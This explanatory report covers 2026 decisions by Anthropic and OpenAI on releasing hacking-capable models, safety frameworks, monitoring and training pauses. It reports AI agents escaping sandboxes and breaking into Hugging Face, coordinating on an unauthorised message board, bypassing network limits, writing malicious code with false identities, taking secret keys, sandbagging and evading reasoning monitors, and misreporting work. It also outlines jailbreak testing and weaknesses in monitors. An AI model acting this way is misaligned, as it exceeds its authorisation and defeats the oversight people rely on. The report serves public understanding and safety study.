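The restriction gave partners time to find and repair flaws before a model of this class became widely available. Once a flaw is fixed everywhere, no attacker can use it, so this benefit does not depend on Fable 5's safeguards and will last after rivals catch up. If Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month lead is right, a competitor following the earlier trend would have matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits in about November. The nine-week restriction covered a useful part of that period, though large organisations often take longer to update all their machines.

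The safeguards also improved. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on them by moving staff from other teams. The clearest measurable result of this work is the sharp drop in the success rate of Anthropic's automated attacker. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in April with the safeguards it had then, many more people could probably have used it to write exploits.

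Anthropic kept the restriction on hacking after the general release in June. It chose to restrict the skill rather than try to remove it from the model, which it had tried to a limited extent with Claude Opus 4.7. In November 2026, it still offered its strongest hacking model, Mythos 5.2, only to organisations it had vetted.

The underlying models have kept improving. On CyScenarioBench, a hacking test, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5, a less expensive model in Anthropic's ordinary range, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, which is higher than the score of Mythos 5.1, a model Anthropic had considered too dangerous to offer to the public without safeguards. In April, Anthropic could keep this level of hacking skill from the public by limiting who had the model, but it now also depends on classifiers to contain that skill in models that ordinary customers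 use.

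## GPT-6 Astra: releasing a model rated Critical for hacking

Anthropic's safety policy had no threshold for hacking when the company restricted Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's framework had one, and in the summer of 2026 GPT-6 Astra became the first model to reach its top level, Critical. OpenAI released the model 27 days after warning that it might reach that level.

OpenAI's staff reached their first conclusion on the night of 6 August, after several days of tests. The next day, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The release began on 3 September.

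In its August warning, OpenAI already wrote as if it expected to release Astra. It called Astra an upcoming model and described tests to make the safeguards "appropriate for a deployment of these capabilities". It did not say when it would release Astra or on what conditions.

### What Critical means

A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. One is that it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and turn them into working "exploits of all severity levels". *Hardened* systems, such as modern browsers, are those whose makers have added strong defences.

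The other condition is that the model can plan and carry out a whole attack on a hardened target, using "novel strategies", when given only a general goal. Told to steal a bank's records, for example, it would invent a new method of attack, break in, find the records and copy them out. According to OpenAI's framework, both conditions are worrying because one person with such a model might be able to hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

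### What the tests found

OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model it had rated High, one level below Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several tests of whether a model can turn a known flaw into an attack.

ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets the flawed code and the fix, and earns credit for up to 16 steps towards running code of its own choosing. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. The score combines five attempts at each flaw, so Astra may have failed some attempts. It may also have remembered some answers. In one task, Astra could not exploit the assigned flaw and instead exploited a different published flaw that it recalled.

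OpenAI therefore built a private version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra exploited these flaws to run its own code much more often than Sol did, while writing far less text. It also found two previously unreported flaws and used them in its attacks.

ExploitGym is broader, with 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. A model gets credit only if it takes control of a remote target, and a second model checks that it used the intended flaw. Astra again beat Sol, particularly when both could write only a little text while working out a solution.

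The other results show a similar gap:

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench: working out what a program does without its source code, best of four tries | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench: breaking software like that used inside OpenAI | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber: finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench: long attacks, solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

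A Critical rating requires more than exploiting known flaws, so the most important evidence came from experts who gave Astra real targets. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. Opening a web page file was then enough for the attack to run commands on the computer. In a separate test, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

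Irregular, a security company that ran the last two tests in the table, saw Astra find previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. One flaw let anybody read and change all the data in a widely used database without logging in. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the targets were different and Astra may have had more time or more copies of itself in OpenAI's tests. But they show that the rating was a judgement. The definition requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI described success against one browser and one operating system. A company that wanted to avoid the label could have argued that two targets were too few. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, although this was easier by 1 September because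 it already had the safeguards for a Critical model in place.

OpenAI also had to use judgement in biology, where it rated Astra High. Astra refused so many questions on one laboratory test that it scored 63%, below the 80% mark. OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90%. Astra did not reach the indicative score on any of the four current tests for Critical biology. OpenAI rated Astra below High for speeding up AI research.

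### What a Critical rating was supposed to trigger

OpenAI's rule for Critical models changed between 2023 and 2026, and so did the definition.

In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) scored each risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical, once before safeguards and once after. It could release a model only if the score after safeguards was Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was High or lower. OpenAI could therefore still release a model rated Critical before safeguards if it added enough of them, which might include limiting the model to trusted users, and new tests gave a low enough score. It also wanted dependable evidence that such a model would not start Critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to.

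In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI dropped the low and medium risk levels and the risk scores assigned after safeguards. It instead required safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model must meet this requirement during development as well as before release.

| Framework | To keep developing a Critical model | To release it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Safeguards must bring its score down to high | Safeguards must bring its score down to medium |
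| April 2025 | Halt until OpenAI has specified Critical-standard safeguards, then minimize the risk sufficiently | Minimize the risk sufficiently |

OpenAI had a good reason to drop the second score, which came from running the same ability tests on the protected model. It later called this approach flawed. A protected model can fail such a test by refusing, so the result is little evidence of whether an attacker could get past the refusals after a week of trying. The 2025 framework instead asks for evidence on each safeguard. But it puts no number on "sufficiently", whereas *medium* had a written definition. The critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the new text generally did not specify how much assurance safeguards had to provide, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

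The 2025 version was stricter in that it made Critical easier to reach. The 2023 definition required a model to exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which Irregular's results suggest Astra could not do. Astra would probably have been rated High under the 2023 version, unless it met the condition about novel attacks. OpenAI would then have needed safeguards that brought it down to Medium, roughly the level at which a model makes a professional hacker twice as fast at important tasks. Astra might have met that requirement, since its safeguards stop most ordinary users from getting help with exploits. So the 2023 version might not have prevented Astra's release.

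In August 2026 OpenAI was still using the 2025 definition. It had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still under way on 18 August. The 2025 text describes security practices for High models in detail but has no equivalent list for Critical ones, so OpenAI had to work out what the Critical standard required while preparing to release a model that had to meet it.

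On 7 August, OpenAI paused the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls and let the others continue. It also delayed some training runs, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in in July. On 1 September, it rated Astra Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient in the same announcement. As a result, OpenAI never had to apply the instruction to halt development to a model that was officially rated Critical but had no safeguards ready.

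OpenAI's 2023 framework held back a dangerous model until it scored lower on a defined scale, whereas the current one holds it back until OpenAI judges the safeguards good enough. If a company builds the safeguards while it is still deciding on the rating, a Critical rating serves as a list of conditions for release. People who want the model released still have to show that the conditions are met, but they no longer have to overcome a presumption against releasing Critical models. The highest hacking tier in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties, repeats the definition of Critical. OpenAI can likewise release a model in that tier once it finds the remaining risk acceptable.

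### Safeguards against hackers

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests even when users disguise them. To test this, it switched off the filters around the model and tried a fixed set of jailbreaks written by other AI models. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for Sol. The comparison somewhat favours Astra, because OpenAI had designed the jailbreaks to defeat earlier models. However, half of them came from a model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise its training examples.

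A refusal rate of 91.5% would not be enough on its own. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten would have a 59% chance of at least one success:

$$1 - 0.915^{10} \approx 0.59.$$

For Sol the figure would be over 99%. The calculation assumes that jailbreaks are independent, whereas a model that resists one often resists similar ones, but it still explains why OpenAI added other protections.

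One of these, like the probe in Fable 5, reads the model's internal activity. In higher-risk uses, it can pause an answer while a second check determines whether to block that answer. Every conversation also goes through a fast classifier that flags hacking and biology, and a slower model reviews whatever is flagged. OpenAI can give suspicious accounts a version of Astra that refuses more, or ban them. By default, Astra completed only 2.4% of requests to write a *proof of concept*, which is code that demonstrates a flaw by exploiting it.

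OpenAI's own testers attacked the whole system, and unlike outsiders, they could read Astra's reasoning and OpenAI's internal rules. They found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. One part of the testers' automated search used about 200,000 hours of computing on AI chips. Four private testing companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, which are based on how many forbidden tasks the jailbreak unlocks and how much of its skill the model keeps.

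### Safeguards against Astra itself

A model that can break into hardened systems could also cause damage when no user wants it to. This happened in July, when other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while working on difficult ExploitGym tasks. Afterward, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted decoy computer systems nearby that the model had no permission to touch. The model could not easily solve the assigned task, but it could get an answer by attacking the decoys.

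Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, though the rate varied slightly between runs. Astra never attacked them, and it solved the real task in 1.3% of cases and otherwise failed without cheating. OpenAI had not trained Astra on decoys like these, although it had penalised cheating in other tasks.

The result covers only two kinds of decoy, and OpenAI warns that it does not show Astra would respect every limit. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra did not always do so in simulations of difficult hacking tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions said nothing about the internet, Astra took malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs. It wrote harmful code for open-source projects unrelated to the task and invented false identities to persuade developers to accept it. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, this happened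 in 2 of 500 runs.

Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, so the institute could not tell whether the model would do the same to real projects. Still, the difference between 60 runs and 2 suggests that Astra follows written limits much better than unwritten ones. This is a drawback because users will often forget to write their limits down.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work, using simulated tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol, but it searched for passwords and keys more often. In one case, a user asked Astra why some notifications were arriving twice, and Astra took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

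For the public release, OpenAI added a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions while the model uses tools, and can pause or end a task. The monitor does not approve each step in advance, so harm can occur before it reacts. Inside the company, a similar system alerts staff who can stop Astra's work. OpenAI also encrypts Astra's weights and now tests new models for misbehaviour before its engineers can use them widely.

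### Reasoning that is harder to read

These monitors rely partly on the model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, says that Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than Sol's and lists this among the most important facts about the launch.

One reason is that Astra can do more without writing its reasoning down. The UK institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes (its "time horizon"), compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute noted that Astra might have seen some of the problems before, which would inflate the figure.

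Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or alternating capital and small letters. In passages of roughly 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. When OpenAI asked Astra a history question and told it to think about anything else, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

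This matters for the ratings because it could make sandbagging harder to catch. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, but nearly all of Sol's. The first layer of the monitoring system that OpenAI uses in practice caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that secretly tried to underperform.

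Astra hid its abilities when instructed to, and OpenAI did not report that it had done so unprompted. But OpenAI's decisions not to rate it Critical in biology or High in AI research rest on low scores, which would understate Astra's abilities if it had deliberately underperformed. The hacking rating is more reliable in this respect because Astra could not have faked a working attack on a browser.

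Monitoring actions as well as reasoning solves part of the problem. In a version of the decoy test, OpenAI ordered Astra to attack the decoys and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra then wrote down less of its reasoning, and sometimes none, even though OpenAI had not asked it to hide anything. A monitor that could also see its actions caught every attack. Breaking into a server leaves evidence, but a deliberate wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide long, complex reasoning inside innocent text, so a harmful plan that needed a lot of thought would probably still be visible.

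OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it was more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions. Astra often recognised that it was being tested, which weakens that argument. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being tested in about half of Apollo's samples, so Apollo considered its low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence in either direction. OpenAI has promised not to accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds other ways to show that a model is well-behaved, but it has not said where the limit is.

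### Who approved the release

OpenAI's staff described the threats, the safeguards and the remaining risk in an internal report, and the system card contains a public summary of it. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on the report, and OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a delegate) then decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The public summary doesn't mention a vote by the board, which was the only body in this process that could have reversed the decision.

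The leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair, who has the final say within the group. Members serve for one year and the leadership decides whether to reappoint them, so an adviser who recommends against a release is disagreeing with the people who will decide whether the adviser stays. Under the 2023 framework, the leadership was to make these appointments "in consultation with the board", but the 2025 version omits that phrase.

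### Daybreak and the staged release

OpenAI released Astra's general abilities to the public on 3 September, but limited its most advanced hacking skills to a small group of testers. It planned to extend them to more defenders through Daybreak (also called Trusted Access for Cyber), its programme for approved security work. Organisations can apply for their teams. Individuals can apply too, but they must prove their identity and turn on stronger account protection, because a stolen account would give a criminal the same access.

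Approved users get a setting called Daybreak Blue, which loosens some of Astra's restrictions:

| Type of work | Astra with standard access | Astra with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof of concept for a flaw | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
| Simulated attacks for defensive testing | 7.4% completed | 76.9% completed |

With Daybreak Blue, Astra also completed every task in a test of finding, analysing and fixing flaws. Defenders need proofs of concept to check which flaws are real and to decide what to fix first. Attackers can start from the same code, so the jump from 2.4% to 92% makes vetting users one of OpenAI's most important safeguards. Some limits remain even for approved users. Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced hacking requests.

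In April, Anthropic had restricted all use of Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to everyone but restricted one set of skills, much as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. Both releases therefore rely on safeguards to keep the public from using the restricted skills. OpenAI expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at first, including long tasks unrelated to security.

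On 29 September, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI updated the system card to describe *dots*, always-on agents powered by Astra. A week earlier, it had released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it rated High.

### What outside testers could check

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran most of the tests and decided that the safeguards were sufficient, and it earns money from the release. Goryachev (2026) pointed out in August that the company was following a framework it had written and that no American law required the steps it took. A company in that position could define the danger narrowly, or find its safeguards sufficient because it had already chosen a launch date.

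OpenAI responds that it publishes its reasoning and lets others test its models. With Astra, it did publish evidence against its own case. It announced its first warning within a day, before it had to, and the system card describes in detail how Astra can evade its monitors. A company interested only in a smooth launch would probably not have volunteered this. Publication also lets outsiders dispute the decision to release Astra, though OpenAI had already made that decision when the system card appeared.

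Outside testers supported OpenAI's main claim about Astra's abilities. Irregular measured a large jump in hacking ability, but Astra failed to break fully hardened targets, which if anything makes OpenAI's rating look cautious. The testers provided less evidence on whether the safeguards were sufficient. Apollo had three days for testing. The UK institute ran out of time to test how well monitors could follow Astra through long tasks, and up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing in its long hacking simulations.

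The framework also promises less independent checking than it once did. In 2023 OpenAI committed to having qualified outsiders audit its evaluations by repeating them or reviewing the methods. The 2025 version provides for outside evaluation when OpenAI thinks a model warrants deeper testing and such testing is "available and feasible". Neither version lets outside testers delay a release. When OpenAI published the system card, the UK institute was still testing whether Astra would attack third parties' software if it believed the targets were real.

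## OpenAI's paused training runs and the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI stopped or delayed several training runs, abandoned one model during training, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. These decisions were based more on what the models did without permission than on how capable they were. Most of the decisions concerned models the public had never used.

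### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models that had fewer safeguards than its public products. The models ran as *agents*, which use software tools to carry out long tasks. They escaped from their isolated computers, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, mostly to look for ways to cheat on the test. METR (2026) investigated with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

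OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and acknowledged that it had missed earlier signs. One of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant that activity was. OpenAI was not monitoring the models' reasoning during these tests. The company found that its newer monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

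Although OpenAI expected many other companies' models to have similar abilities soon, it quarantined the research model's weights and began pausing its own training.

### What stopped, and for how long

| What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | Condition for restarting | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release | The Hugging Face break-in | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring | After two weeks |
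| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The break-in, and signs that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical for hacking | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment from smaller runs | 28 August |
| All training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training reached the internet on 20 September | Confirmation that the gap was closed, and further attempts to break the system | 1 October |

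On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service that it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, and later let some of the work resume under tighter limits. The two-week pause affected only one kind of training. In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI stressed that it had not paused all research, training or products. The company announced the pause on 18 August, after the pause had ended, and gave its length but not its dates. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

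The largest run stayed on hold longer. On 26 August OpenAI was still waiting for more evidence of alignment, and it restarted the run two days later. On 1 September it explained the restart by saying that its new safety and security requirements were in place, but it did not describe what the smaller runs had shown. The paused runs were for future versions of Astra, so OpenAI had resumed work on those versions four days before it publicly rated Astra itself Critical.

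Anthropic said on 14 August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. About two weeks later, it disclosed its own training pause, which had lasted several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) traced that pause to two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

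### The incident of 20 September

OpenAI's broadest pause in training runs followed a much smaller incident than the one in July. During a training run, an agent had to identify the author of a blog post from clues, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot.

The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). In August, OpenAI had told staff to pause any activity that triggered one of its most severe alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.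 If this was one of those alerts, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

Although the agent did little harm, OpenAI paused other training runs too, because its safety case had wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI could no longer rely on that assumption for any run, whether or not the run's agent had misbehaved. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though its training rewards already penalised this behaviour.

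OpenAI made the pause public on 25 September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) reported that the company expected to need to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

### The evidence for restarting

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. It said the pause lasted 11 days, in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count starts on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the affected run. It decided to pause its other runs only later, so those may have stopped for less time.

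To test its defences, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research systems. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they found weaknesses in almost all of the few connected services OpenAI had kept for purposes such as logging and authentication. The agents also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring and stopping runs.

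OpenAI now trains its most advanced models offline and plans to continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not explain what those safeguards would be.

In the statement that The Tribune quoted, OpenAI's main evidence for restarting was that its testers had found no easy way for agents to get online without the monitors noticing. That finding does not rule out routes that are hard to exploit, or easy ones that the monitors would notice. On 20 September the alert came quickly but the run continued for hours, so the new shutdown system matters at least as much as the repaired flaws.

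The evidence will also become outdated as agents improve. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra called securing test environments a "losing battle" if developers do nothing else. She expects agents to be much more capable within six months. If they still have the same motivations, they will look for holes that today's agents could not find. OpenAI says it now attacks its own systems continuously, which should help if the attacking agents are as capable as those in training.

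### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

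In tests, the model sometimes proceeded without asking permission or used outside tools when it was unsafe to do so. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing The Wall Street Journal, added that the model sometimes misreported what it had and had not done. Rai (2026) noted in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor. GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model involved in the 20 September incident.

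None of these reasons concerned GPT-6.1 Astra's capabilities, and a capability threshold would not have distinguished it from GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, which was rated Critical, because it had judged that model's behaviour and safeguards good enough.

Jain described a trade-off between staying within limits and avoiding "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Customers want this because an agent that stops at every obstacle is little use for long tasks. But the same persistence can lead an agent to work around a restriction, and it contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face. In that incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

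Scientists who commented for the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it strange that anyone would debate it, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also said OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation, and he wanted independent oversight of such decisions.

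The car comparison is harder to apply to the model customers already had. On the day of the announcement, the UK institute published a study in which GPT-6 Astra spontaneously carried out simulated cyberattacks significantly more often than two of its predecessors, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra on sale. This may have been reasonable, because the public version runs under a monitor that can stop it and the attacks took place only in simulation. Still, the same worrying behaviour can block the release of a new model, which must first pass a review, while an older model stays in use.

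### What GPT-6.2 Astra achieved

Press reports described GPT-6.1 Astra as scrapped, shelved or delayed. In November, OpenAI wrote that it held back such models when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. By then it had a newer model ready, GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, includes a section on "blocker deception", which concerns whether a model reports the obstacles it meets. On most alignment tests, particularly those in which it worked as an agent, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the last model OpenAI had released. But it was somewhat more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Honest reporting was also one of the two points on which GPT-6.1 Astra had failed.

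Failing to mention an obstacle is less serious than inventing a result, though it may still lead a user to rely on unfinished work. OpenAI may have had good reasons to treat GPT-6.2 Astra differently from the model it withheld. Outsiders cannot judge whether it did, because they have no comparable scores for GPT-6.1 Astra and do not know what threshold OpenAI set for release.

Equal scores may also overstate how well the newer model behaves. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argued in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI was losing ground if its scores only stayed the same, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenges to grow. GPT-6.2 Astra was also more capable, and was the first model OpenAI released that it rated High for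 speeding up AI research.

### Models that may never leave the company

A developer can still use a model that it withholds from the public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article of 24 November (Mills, 2026), drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. These sources said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the strongest models for internal use and sell products built on them. The sources were anonymous, and their number is little indication of what share of the staff agrees with them.

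Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. It said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

The incidents of 2026 support Anthropic's reply. The models behind the Hugging Face break-in and the 20 September incident were both unreleased. Keeping a model inside the company prevents customers from misusing it, but its agents then work close to the systems the company uses to train and test other models.

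OpenAI had already withdrawn one model from internal use. The model could work on a task for a very long time, and OpenAI found that it often kept looking for a way around a restriction where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. OpenAI later restored limited access with a new monitor. When the monitor pauses a session, the user can review what happened and decide whether the model should continue, according to IT Brief UK. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new controls caught far more of the misbehaviour. This result is encouraging, but a monitor should do well on cases its designers have already studied.

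Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company too, but had "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. A model could therefore fail to meet OpenAI's standard for release and still be acceptable for staff to use. OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" look at the conclusions of its safety reviews, with oversight from a board committee.

### Calls for a joint slowdown

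More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the development of the most advanced AI if necessary. The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours.

On 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki went further in an essay called *An Alien Mind*, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Altman called the essay important and endorsed Amodei's proposal that the industry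 slow down and submit its models to outside evaluation.

The reason for slowing down jointly is the one Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* relays a similar argument, that OpenAI risks being "replaced by Anthropic" if it keeps slowing down while its rivals do not. Commercial interests are also involved. Nolan noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and each could gain from looking careful and from limits that bind its competitors. Barez warned that companies might capture regulation for their own benefit.

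Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed warnings of human extinction as "doomsday narratives". He regarded AI safety as an engineering problem and argued that nobody could solve it if it were anything else. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who formerly advised President Trump on AI, thought some caution was justified but said the warnings were "becoming a panic". He wanted AI companies to manage the risks themselves. Trump called fears that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax" and said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it was ahead of China. But he agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI's dangers.

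Huang's view on engineering and Pachocki's view on speed could both be right. OpenAI spent its September pause on engineering work, and the disagreement is over whether developers should keep building stronger models before such work is finished. Sacks's approach is fairly close to what OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, but their leaders doubt that companies can keep doing it while they compete. Trump's argument about China applies mainly to a long slowdown, since a country that leads "by a lot", as he put it, would still be ahead after losing two weeks.

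Barez thought developers were moving towards agreement on a slowdown but had not yet worked out how to coordinate during one. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thought slowing down was beside the point and wanted governments to set enforceable limits.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not give a total cost. Experts estimated that it spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power to investigate the break-in, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company also moved staff to security and alignment work.

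The new monitoring may reduce the work OpenAI can do with its models more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors, although the figure varies widely between tasks. With a fixed supply of computers, OpenAI could do only about 83% (1/1.2) as much of this work. Over a year, that is equivalent to stopping the work for about two months, compared with 25 days for the two-week and 11-day pauses combined.

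OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new model. This short delay doesn't show how much a year-long pause would harm a developer, because competitors would have far more time to win over its customers and staff.

### Whether outsiders could check

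Outsiders could see that GPT-6.1 Astra was not on sale, but they cannot see whether a lab has paused training. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, said it is "always hard to tell from the outside" whether a lab is sincere about pausing. Even an accurate announcement can give the wrong impression. OpenAI announced its two-week pause after the fact, and disclosed that training had restarted on 1 October only three weeks later.

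Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the pauses a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. That would require companies to agree in advance on what triggers a pause and let someone else inspect their computing records. OpenAI has promised clearer internal rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but it did not identify those people in its August account of the break-in.

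Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the July break-in, relying heavily on AI agents to read the large volume of evidence. In a separate review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training had resumed.

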